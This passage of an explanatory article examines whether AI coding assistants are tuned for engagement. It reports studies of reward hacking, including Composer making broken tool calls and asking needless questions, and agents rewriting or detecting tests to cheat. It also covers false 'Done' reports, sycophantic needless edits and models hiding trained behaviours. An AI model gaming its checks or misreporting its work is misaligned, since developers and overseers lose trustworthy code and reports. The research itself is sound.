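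According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible accept rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model shows 100 suggestions of 10 characters each and developers accept 40, while another shows 100 suggestions of 100 characters each and developers accept 25. The first model has the higher accept rate, but if 80% of the accepted text stays in the code in both cases, the first contributes 320 characters and the second contributes 2,000.

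GitHub therefore also started optimising for accepted-and-retained characters, a form of edit persistence that counts how much of the suggested text stays in the developer's code. Its new model increased this measure by 20% and the accept rate by 12%. Before releasing a model, GitHub checks whether the model's code builds and passes tests, has a language model score the code for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and asks its own developers to try the model. It then runs A/B tests and ships the model only if the improvements in GitHub's measures are statistically significant.

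Counting characters could replace the preference for short suggestions with one for long ones. During an early round of reinforcement learning, GitHub's model produced longer completions with too many comments, the notes in code that a computer ignores. GitHub describes this as reward hacking and penalised unnecessary comments in response. It doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem, so the character count may not have been responsible.

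GitHub has also reduced interruptions in another feature, which predicts a developer's next edit. It trained the feature's model using a language model as the judge, rather than live users' reactions, and told the judge to consider whether the proposed change was easy for people to read. The table compares the model's three updates in 2025 with Cursor's. The last column is the product of the two results, on the assumption that the number of opportunities stayed the same.

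| Update | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April update showed developers more suggestions, and they complained that there were too many. GitHub made the model offer suggestions less often in May and again in November, even though the November change probably reduced the number that developers accepted. If GitHub had wanted to maximise use of the feature, it would have had little reason to release the November model. Developers also hid suggestions less often after every update.

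### A new Composer every five hours

Developers give a clear yes or no to an autocomplete suggestion within seconds. An agent such as Composer may edit several files before the developer responds, and its work is harder to judge from a single reaction. Even so, Cursor began training Composer on live use too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They argue that a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer.

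Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of the model. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, and runs it on CursorBench and other tests. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The company wants speed so that it can train each version on reactions to its own behaviour, not to an earlier model's. Training on older reactions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

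Live training can't replace simulation, because people won't give feedback on a model until it is good enough to use. In live use, the model also makes only one attempt at each request, instead of 16 or 128 that can be compared. As Dzhulgakov points out, a failed attempt wastes some computing time in a simulation, but it wastes a customer's time in the live product.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward. Cassano says the company looks for signals that users were "happy or sad" about a response. A reply in the Cursor user forum thread *Train on anonymized “successful user-correction” events* lists accepted and rejected changes, follow-up behaviour and explicit feedback among the signals the company uses in training and evaluation. Some of these signals measure approval, so Composer's training creates some of the same pressure that made chatbots flatter people.

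Jackson and colleagues report three results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

- The agent's edits remained in the project 2.28% more often.
- Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.
- Latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%.

These are modest changes. If the increase is relative and 80% of edits remained before, nearly 82% would remain afterwards. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting levels, the number of users, the margin of error or how long an edit had to last. Cursor also seems to train on signals close to edit persistence and satisfaction, so improvements in those two measures mainly show that the training improved what it targeted.

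Still, these results would tend to make sessions shorter. Dissatisfied follow-ups could have fallen because the model became more reassuring without writing better code. But people also kept more of its edits, which makes it more likely that the code improved.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned ways to score better without helping the developer. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, so those failures never counted against it.

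This can happen without anything like a human motive. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and it succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training makes genuine failures less likely, and the model can learn to make broken calls instead. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

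Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the developer clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to put off editing never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

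For example, suppose an edit earns 1 point if the developer keeps it and loses 1 if she undoes it, while a question earns 0. On a difficult request, the model has a 40% chance of making an edit she would keep. A useful question would raise that chance to 80%, and a needless one wouldn't change it. One possible fix is to subtract 0.3 points for every question.

| What the model does | Original reward | With 0.3 off per question |
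|---|---|---|
| Edits immediately | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Asks a question and never edits | 0 | −0.3 |
| Asks a needless question, then edits | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Asks a useful question, then edits | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Under the original reward, if no useful question is available, the model does best by asking something anyway and never editing. It can keep asking because further questions don't reduce its reward. With the penalty, it does better to attempt the edit. If a useful question is available, the best choice is still to ask it and then edit. Cursor says it changed the reward to stabilise the model's behaviour but hasn't described the change, so its fix may be quite different.

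Cursor Tab's reward also gives 0 for making no suggestion, which works well because the developer can keep typing. But if she has asked an agent to fix a bug and it responds with a question, she has to answer before she gets anything.

Composer asked needless questions because its training reward made writing code risky and asking questions safe. Such questions add turns, so someone who saw only Composer's conversations could easily have mistaken the questions for evidence of training for engagement.

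### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, they write, while real users are "less forgiving". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher score means a better model by definition, and that every attempted hack works like a bug report.

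Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and use tricks that raise its reward there. A trick that works only in a simulation won't help a developer with a real project, and her reaction may show that it didn't help.

But the two hacks don't support the claim very well. Developers presumably disliked having a task left undone by a broken tool call, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Needless questions must have annoyed some people too, yet the model was still rewarded for them, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits. Monitoring works in simulations as well, and Cursor needed it there to discover that Composer 2.5 was recovering deleted code from leftover files.

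Users can report only the problems they notice. If an agent's login fix stops the error but introduces a security hole, the developer may thank it and move on to the next feature. Heule and Katz describe moving on as a strong sign that the agent did its job, so a measure based on that sign would count the fix as a success. Live feedback helps catch failures that developers see quickly, provided the company counts them, but it does much less to prevent a model from writing code that looks fine and fails later.

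### Which developers' reactions count?

Other companies have said less about how they use developers' reactions. In April 2026, GitHub began training models on data from individual Copilot subscribers and free users who don't opt out. The data can include suggestions that people accepted or modified, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained models on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and gave higher accept rates as an example of how the models had improved, though it had previously warned against relying too heavily on that measure.

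Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company trains on Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user's settings allow it. Claude Code sometimes asks how a session is going. Anthropic says it can't use the answers to train its models, but its *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI gives Codex users a separate setting that controls whether it can train on their full coding environments.

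GitHub doesn't train on data from its business plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on business customers' data by default. The reactions used in training may therefore come disproportionately from people who work alone, without a colleague to review their code and catch what they missed.

These policies cover what data a company may use, but not what it rewards in training. A company could turn a session into a simulated task graded by tests, so the reward wouldn't depend on anyone's approval. It could also use the same session to train a reward model that predicts what pleases developers.

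Cognition has published a measure that comes closer to engagement. It tested SWE-1 on Windsurf users without telling them which model they had, and counted the average number of lines per user per day that they accepted and kept. Cognition says this reflects both how helpful the model is each time and whether people want to keep using it, and it describes satisfied users as "repeat customers". The measure is roughly

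lines per user per day = requests per user per day × lines kept per request

If a developer makes ten requests a day and keeps 20 lines from each, the daily total is 200 lines. That total doubles if she makes twice as many requests, or if the model writes 40 lines to do what it used to do in 20. More requests could mean that she is getting more done or that the model needs more attempts. Cognition also measured what share of the changes to files its agent edited came from the agent, partly to control for how often people used it. It presented both measures as ways to evaluate the model and didn't say that it had trained on either.

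### From an accept to a later defect

Some of these signals are much closer to the user's goal than others. The table ranks five of them, starting with the closest.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later defects | Weeks or months | Bugs that nobody reports or can trace to the change |
| Edit persistence over several weeks | Weeks | Bad code that nobody has got round to fixing |
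| Passing tests | Seconds or minutes | Anything the tests don't cover, including a misunderstood request |
| Follow-up sentiment | Minutes to hours | Faults the developer hasn't noticed, and the effect of a pleasant tone |
| Accept rate | Seconds | Everything that happens after the developer accepts |

Whether edit persistence or passing tests should rank higher is debatable. In the chatty login session, the test passed but a colleague had to undo half the edits, so persistence was the better guide. But if a developer writes thorough tests for exactly what she wants, passing them could be stronger evidence than code surviving for a month. Persistence over a few minutes belongs near the bottom of the ranking, because it shows little beyond the fact that she didn't immediately regret accepting the code.

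Later defects come first because they show whether the program works for the people who depend on it. But a change can be free of defects and still not be what the developer wanted, and none of the five signals measures her understanding.

Frequent updates also make the best signals hard to use. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a defect that appeared after 90 days would have come from a model 432 versions old. The company could still use the defect to evaluate its approach or design better tests, but not to train the current version on reactions to its own behaviour. A company might get round this with a simulation in which a model builds a feature and then extends it several times, and the original code is rewarded for how easy it was to change.

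### When an agent works for hours

Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most interactions were still fairly short, so Cursor usually got feedback within an hour of an edit. They expected agents to work in the background for longer and hear from the user only every few hours. They argued that this less frequent feedback would be clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

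Training on this feedback is harder when developers respond less often. A developer who responds every 15 minutes gives 32 reactions in an eight-hour day, while one who checks in every four hours gives two. Each of those two reactions covers hundreds of actions, so it is harder to tell which actions helped. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten its training cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

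Cursor has partly dealt with this by correcting particular mistakes itself. If an agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls, the mistake hardly affects its final score. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint made the model less likely to choose the wrong tool, and Cursor then trained it to behave the same way without the hint. Cursor also used this method for coding style and how the model communicates. On long tasks, this may give the company's own idea of good behaviour more influence over the model and users' reactions less.

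Longer tasks could bring feedback closer to what developers want. If the agent replies only once, at the end, the developer has fewer pleasant replies to reward, and she can check whether a new login page, for example, works before she responds. But her reaction will be more informative only if she examines the result, and after four hours of an agent's work there may be thousands of lines to read. If she just runs the tests, sees them pass and thanks the agent, the company learns little that it couldn't have learned in a simulation.

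## Do coding assistants behave as if engagement were the aim?

Coding assistants have several habits that one might expect from a product tuned for engagement. They agree too readily, change code that was already right and announce success too early. Some of these habits lead to extra turns for developers. But at least five explanations are possible, and they predict much of the same behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
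|---|---|
| Training for engagement | More turns than the work needs, with no better result |
| Training on approval | Agreement and good news, whether or not they prolong the session |
| Training on tests and finished tasks | Edits and passing tests, even when the right response is to stop |
| Limited ability | Mistakes that clearer instructions don't cure |
| A vague request | Fewer problems when the developer says exactly what she wants |

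More than one of these can be true of the same product, and a single transcript will usually fit several.

### Agreeing with a developer who is wrong

Compliments are the most noticeable form of flattery, but agreement does more damage in a coding tool because the agent acts on it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor a program (tidy its structure without changing what it does). The 60 programs were textbook algorithms and highly graded student coursework, and the simulated developer never said what to change or why. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first round, so a sensible agent would have stopped after one or two rounds. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the algorithms, the total amount of code they changed before first stopping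 was 8 to 31 times the program's original length, depending on the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop editing the algorithms, after about three rounds. When the requests continued, it started again and changed an amount of code almost seven times the program's original length. Some models also edited the code while saying that it needed no changes. On the coursework, Opus did this in 72% of the turns in which it said so. That figure may be too high, because Jiang and colleagues found these statements with a keyword search and treated flagged turns that contained edits inconsistently. They counted them as search errors when assessing the search, but as contradictions when assessing the models.

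The paper attributes the behaviour to sycophancy. But the simulated developer, which the paper describes as "semi-adversarial", asked for an edit every time, and an agent that obeys the same request ten times may just be following instructions. The experiment also fixed the number of turns, so it can't show whether compliance prolongs a session. Refusing might prolong it more, since the agent asked the developer for a concrete goal in 275 of the 454 turns without an edit.

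The case is clearer when a developer complains about code that works. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of these mistaken complaints, which wasted turns and broke working code. Telling agents to stand firm is a poor remedy. With one model, agents given such rules left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid complaints. An agent that kept a separate record of its claims about each requirement attempted a fix after all 11 valid bug reports while protecting the parts it had finished.

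Models show the same weakness in code review. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested whether models could spot code smells, which are signs of poor design. When the prompt hinted at an answer, models changed up to 72% of their verdicts on identical code. In the worst cases, they agreed with a misleading hint more than 90% of the time.

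Training on approval explains these results well, because a developer who thinks her code is broken will probably prefer an agent that tries to fix it.

### Offers of further work

Coding assistants' offers of further work are the equivalent of ChatGPT's teaser endings, and there is little published evidence on them. *EUDAIMONIA* counted engagement hooks in chatbots but excluded programming requests.

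The closest evidence concerns needless requests for permission. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 38% of these episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, in some cases by continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had told it not to.

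Each needless question adds a turn, which fits the engagement explanation. But the same category includes agents that ran destructive commands without permission, and a company that trains its agent to avoid this may end up with one that asks too often. A faulty task reward can also produce needless questions, as it did with Cursor's Composer. A better measurement would be how often developers accept an agent's offers and keep the results. If they keep most of the extra work, the offers are useful.

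### Long patches and short reports

Agents usually submit longer patches (sets of code changes) than developers write for the same problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, call this bloat and argue that it makes agents' work harder to check. Unnecessary code also costs more under token pricing.

Length alone doesn't show that the extra code is unnecessary. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) checked for unneeded code in 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They removed each block of changes in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with developers' own patches.

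On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. When Goel and colleagues counted only code, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer. About 11% of the agents' code blocks were unnecessary, compared with 14% of the developers'.

Tests use tokens too, so these results don't rule out the influence of token pricing. The added tests were useful, though. They caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

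The comparison with developers depends on the check used. Under a stricter check, which also looked at how each block changed the program's behaviour, the agents did worse than the developers by 4.5 percentage points. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, most of the extra edits were code, although agents and developers had similar shares of unneeded blocks. Unneeded code isn't harmless either, since 89% of the unneeded blocks the researchers checked on SWE-bench Verified changed what the program did.

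Models also differ a lot in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34, so solving that many tasks doesn't require as much excess code as Gemini left.

Coding agents tend to say too little when they describe their work. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of the work at different points in 37 coding tasks. Readers who had only the agents' reports recovered 52% of the answers, while readers with the full record recovered 93%. The agents could answer almost all of the questions when asked. They could be withholding information so that developers have to ask for it, but a preference for short summaries would have the same effect.

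### Edits nobody asked for

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible fix. One bug required changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 fixed it by deleting five lines and adding 60, including checks and conversions that no test required. When the researchers also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, excess editing fell by about a third on average and the success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning also reduced over-editing.

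Coding agents sometimes edit code that needs no change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across five models, agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. The table shows how the instructions affected two of the models.

| Instruction | Needless edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
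|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35% | 40% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 44% | 64% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 35% | 53% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 20% | 12% |

Gloaguen and colleagues think the likely cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. If every training task contains a real bug, an agent that leaves the code alone always scores zero, so it never learns that this can be the right answer. Engagement explains the result less well, because each agent worked through its bug report alone, with no user to keep in conversation.

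Limited ability is also part of the cause. When an earlier patch had only partly fixed the bug, Sonnet edited the code in only 29% of cases, and the instruction that had worked best on bugs that were already fixed reduced this to 19%. It often couldn't tell working code from broken code. Similarly, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that prompting Claude and GPT-5 to check their interpretation before editing barely changed how many tasks they solved. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) suggests a reason, as it found that agents were wrong in about 14% of their claims about how the code worked or what their changes would do, but in only 5.5% of their claims about what the task required.

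In real sessions, the problem is sometimes that the developer's request is incomplete. Tang and colleagues found that agents misread the developer's intention in 27% of episodes, and in 44% of those the request had left out something important. One developer who asked for pagination wanted numbered pages but got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. In another 10% of episodes, the agent went beyond the request, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. An AI judge assigned these causes, and it agreed with human experts on only 72% of the cases they checked.

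### Saying "Done" too early

False reports of success are the best-documented cause of extra turns. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 37% of the reports.

The study also examined claims that agents admitted were wrong after developers challenged them. Most of these claims overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request hadn't changed. Sorting out such problems took users 4.3 more messages on average, with a median of three. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

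An agent tuned for engagement might produce those extra messages, but it could get them more easily by honestly reporting that the login test still fails, because the developer would almost certainly reply. If it falsely reports success, she may believe it and close the window.

Errors in agents' reports do seem to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, and it is hard to be wrong when admitting failure. Still, if the agents had merely lost track of their work, they would probably have sometimes understated what they had done.

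Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues warn that an AI judge that accepts an agent's claims without checking the records will reward what the agent reports instead of what it did. In Tang and colleagues' data, problems per turn fell overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of the problems.

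### Why cheating on tests isn't evidence of engagement tuning

An agent can also make a false claim look true by cheating on the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions implied that a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

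GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version built from SWE-bench by cheating, and 54% in another. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or created objects that counted as equal to anything. These are 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the experiments show what influences cheating. On a set of simpler problems, replacing a loose prompt with one that told the agent to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the harder set, giving it the option to stop and call for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9%, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

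Cheating of this kind points to a faulty task reward, one that pays for a passing test whether or not the program works.

A reward for engagement would give the agent little reason to cheat, because the developer has one less reason to write another message once the test passes. If the agent had said that the test was wrong, she would have needed to read the explanation and reply. She may come back a month later when customers can't log in, but a reward calculated when the tests finish can't depend on that visit.

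### Two sessions with Claude

Some developers think they have seen engagement tuning. In *The Destructive Optimization Problem in Large Language Model Assistance*, Harcej (2025) describes two web development sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of ten hours and one of six. Claude repeatedly broke his files, apologised eloquently and tried again. He needed an engineer to repair the damage from the first session. In the second, Claude used the text-editing command sed more than 30 times and kept using it after he told it to stop.

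Harcej concludes that Claude's training rewarded it mainly for keeping him in the conversation. He proposes a formula for the reward, with a weight of 0.7 on engagement, 0.2 on seeming competent, 0.08 on apparent progress and 0.02 on actual success. He guessed these weights from Claude's behaviour and offers them as an approximation, but different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose Claude has failed three times and can either try again or give up. A reward for engagement would favour trying again because that keeps the session going. A reward for finished tasks alone would also favour trying again, because an attempt with a 5% chance of success scores 0.05 on average and giving up scores 0. A reward for approval might favour the apology. Harcej's transcript records what Claude did, but not how training would have scored the alternatives.

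It is also hard to think of a reply that would count against his theory, because he argues that confident claims and admissions of failure both kept him engaged. In the sixth hour of the second session, Claude suggested stopping, which would be odd for a system tuned for engagement. He was also paying about $20 a month for a subscription, so the long sessions probably cost Anthropic money.

Even a much longer record of bad sessions would be weak evidence, because people write about the worst ones. Suppose sessions this bad make up 3 in 10,000 with an engagement-tuned assistant and 2 in 10,000 with one trained only to finish tasks. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of engagement tuning should raise it to about 14% after seeing one randomly chosen session go this badly. But Harcej's sessions weren't a random sample. In a million sessions, the engagement-tuned assistant would produce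 about 300 this bad and the other about 200, so an angry blog post would be likely with either.

His account is still a useful description of what went wrong. An agent that repeats a failed method after the user has forbidden it is a serious problem whatever the cause.

Druska asks more generally how tuning a model for conversation affects agents that run for hours. A habit that suits a chat, such as checking in with the user after every step, could make a long-running agent stop when it should carry on. The unwanted requests for confirmation in Tang and colleagues' sessions could be an example. But approval training could produce the same habit, because the people who compare replies may like being consulted.

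### When a model confesses

Harcej's evidence includes what Claude said about itself. In the third hour of the second session, it wrote, "I'm optimizing for appearing helpful in the short term rather than actually being helpful". This describes seeking approval, not longer sessions. Claude also wrote it after hours of failure, in a reply that told him he was right to be angry, and a sycophantic model would agree with an accusation whether or not it was true.

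Language models can't look up the reward used to train them. They produce a plausible answer, and the prompt strongly influences what seems plausible. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, for example, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B what made it different from other AI assistants. It answered, "My goal is to prioritize and maximize user engagement through conversation", and added that it might ask follow-up questions or explore tangents to keep people talking.

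The model that gave this answer was the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and the researchers hadn't trained it to pursue any special goal. But in the prompt, they told it that it was a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with a specific goal that made it behave differently, and ordered it to state the goal plainly. They added, "Never claim that you have no special goal", so the model had to name one. Without this context, the answer could be mistaken for a leak from Meta. Prasanna and colleagues call such answers confabulated, meaning that the model made them up. The model often named maximising engagement, perhaps because so much has been written about technology companies doing it.

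An AI auditor's conclusions also depended on the prompt given to the model. The auditor read 50 of the model's answers at a time and tried to identify its hidden behaviour, if it had any. In 8% of trials with the prompt that demanded a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour. With a prompt that only gave the model its fictional name, the auditor did so in 53%.

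Models that do have a hidden behaviour may deny it. The researchers also questioned 14 models that other researchers had trained to behave in some unusual way and then to conceal it. These models admitted the behaviour in about 4% of answers under the plain prompt and 22% under the demanding one. Self-reports can still suggest what to investigate. When the researchers trained fresh copies of Llama on these models' ordinary replies, the copies described the hidden behaviour in up to 65% of answers on average. But the researchers could check those answers because they knew what the behaviour was, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could check Claude's confession to Harcej.

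### A test that could separate the explanations

A vendor could settle much of this question by training two versions of one model on the same tasks, with the same rewards for passing tests and writing good code. One version would get an additional reward when developers came back the next day. The vendor would then randomly assign developers to the two versions and count turns, tokens and later repairs.

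The design rules out most rival explanations because both versions start with the same ability and learn from the same tests, and random assignment gives them equally vague requests on average. A third version, rewarded for thumbs-up ratings instead of return visits, would show the effect of approval training alone.

The vendor also has to hold success constant. If the retention version failed more of the hard tasks, the tasks it solved would be easier on average and might take fewer turns, which would hide any padding. The vendor could choose versions with equal success rates and compare them on tasks that both can solve.

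Here are some invented results. Each later repair takes eight turns, and the last column adds those turns to the original session.

| Version | Tasks solved | Turns per solved task | Tokens per solved task | Later repairs per 100 solved tasks | Turns including repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retention reward | 80% | 3.0 | 60,000 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Retention reward, possible result A | 80% | 4.2 | 84,000 | 20 | 5.8 |
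| Retention reward, possible result B | 80% | 4.2 | 84,000 | 4 | 4.5 |

In both possible results, the retention reward adds 1.2 turns and 24,000 tokens to each task. Result A would be good evidence of padding, since developers do more work for code that needs just as many repairs. In result B, the extra turns save developers at least as much work as they add, perhaps because the agent asks better questions or tests its work more thoroughly. If the retention reward changed none of the measures, that would count against the critics.

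The test needn't be large to find an effect of this size. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks each version needs is

n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If the number of turns per task has a standard deviation of 4, detecting a difference of 1.2 turns takes about 180 tasks per version. Detecting a difference of 0.1 turns takes 25,600 tasks per version. A company with millions of users could easily run that many, but a university lab probably couldn't.

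*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices a debugging exercise with an assistant that was either highly sycophantic or less so. The researchers instructed the highly sycophantic version to affirm the user's beliefs even when they were wrong, and never to hint at a better answer. The experiment can show how sycophancy affects people fixing code, but not which kind of training causes it, because the researchers produced the behaviour with a prompt.

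### What outsiders can find out

Only the vendors have the reward weights, the A/B test results and the records of which developers came back. Customers have some of the evidence about later repairs, but it is usually in private projects.

Outsiders can learn a lot from the sessions that developers publish, as Tang and colleagues' work shows, but the data have gaps. Many of the logs don't record which model the developer used. In the collection that does, Claude models wrote 95% of the responses, so the researchers couldn't compare companies. The developers are volunteers, and a problem appears in the data only if someone complained about it in the chat, so the data miss any mistakes by the agent that developers quietly correct.

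Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a coding agent's report with the log of its work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Companies that use coding agents could run a similar detector on their own records to see whether false reports become more common after an update.

Researchers could also run the retention experiment themselves on a model with downloadable weights, rewarding it when simulated developers decide to come back. This would show whether such a reward tends to produce padding, needless questions or better work, and which appears first. They could then look for the same pattern in commercial products by giving successive versions identical tasks. A match would justify asking the vendor what it had changed, but it wouldn't prove that the vendor had rewarded return visits.

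## Why do developers keep prompting, and do they get more done?

Developers may find a coding assistant hard to stop using even if nobody trained it to keep them coming back. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) compares the experience to gambling. She works at an AI company and uses AI every day, but she worries about people generating large amounts of code that nobody will read.

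Her argument starts with flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. Flow requires a challenge that suits the person's skills and clear signs of how well they are doing. Gamblers can become just as absorbed without either, which researchers call dark flow. Thomas thinks vibe coding often resembles it. Developers may not learn for weeks whether the code is any good, so each prompt has an uncertain reward. They feel in control because they choose between options, but the model wrote those options, which may lead them somewhere they wouldn't have gone. A screen full of new code also feels like progress, even if it is too complicated to maintain.

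### A 20-cent bet that returns 15 cents

The last of these points comes from research on slot machines. On many modern machines, a player can bet one cent on each of 20 lines at once. If a few lines win and she gets 15 cents back, she has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) recruited regular gamblers at an Ontario casino to play a simulator housed in a real slot machine cabinet. Each person played 250 spins of a 20-line game and 250 of a one-line game. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games paid back 92.4% of the money bet.

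| Result of a spin | 20-line game | One-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 168 | 237 |
| 1–19 cents back (a disguised loss) | 49 | 0 |
| 21–80 cents back | 21 | 2 |
| $1 or more back | 12 | 11 |

Either game cost the player about $3.80 overall, but the 20-line game celebrated 82 spins and the one-line game only 13.

A hidden sensor measured how hard people pressed the spin button, which earlier experiments had linked to excitement. The 136 players in the analysis pressed harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and about as hard as after a small win. About 76% preferred the 20-line game. Players with more severe gambling problems also reported more dark flow, especially in that game, though this doesn't show that the game caused their problems.

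The effect depends partly on how the machine presents the result. When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced the cheerful sound after disguised losses with a negative one, gamblers reacted to these losses more as they do to ordinary ones. The nearest equivalent in coding is probably an agent that reports "Done" when the login test still fails. An accurate report would show the user that the test failed.

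### Two months of unused tools

Thomas's main example is Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source developer. In *Agent Psychosis* (Ronacher, 2026), he writes that when he first got hooked on Claude he didn't sleep, and spent two months "excessively prompting the thing and wasting tokens". He built many tools and felt great about them, then realised that he wasn't using some and that others didn't work as he had expected. Building something had become so easy that polishing it, or even using it, seemed hard by comparison.

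Thomas sees these tools as losses disguised as wins. The comparison fits his account, because he enjoyed the apparent success and discovered the loss later. But Ronacher also calls agents "amazing and a huge productivity boost". He used one to translate MiniJinja, a software library, into another programming language, and considered its use of 2.2 million tokens remarkably efficient. He blames the waste mainly on letting agents run without supervision or critical thought. If he is right, developers can get better results by paying closer attention, which slot machine players can't do.

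### What researchers have measured in developers

Most of the measurements behind the analogy come from gamblers. The work that Thomas cites includes no published equivalent for developers of Dixon's button sensor or of the research on near misses, such as spins that almost win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a review of slot machine research, found large changes in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, after near misses in 10 of 11 studies. A fix that almost works might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

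One experiment, *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), did measure developers' brain activity, using headsets that record electrical signals at the scalp. The 11 participants, all students, used Copilot's chat assistant in one 20-minute session, which left most of the editing to them, and Cursor's agent in another. The researchers compared brain activity at the left and right of the forehead. Psychologists use this comparison as a rough measure of whether someone is drawn to a task or inclined to avoid it.

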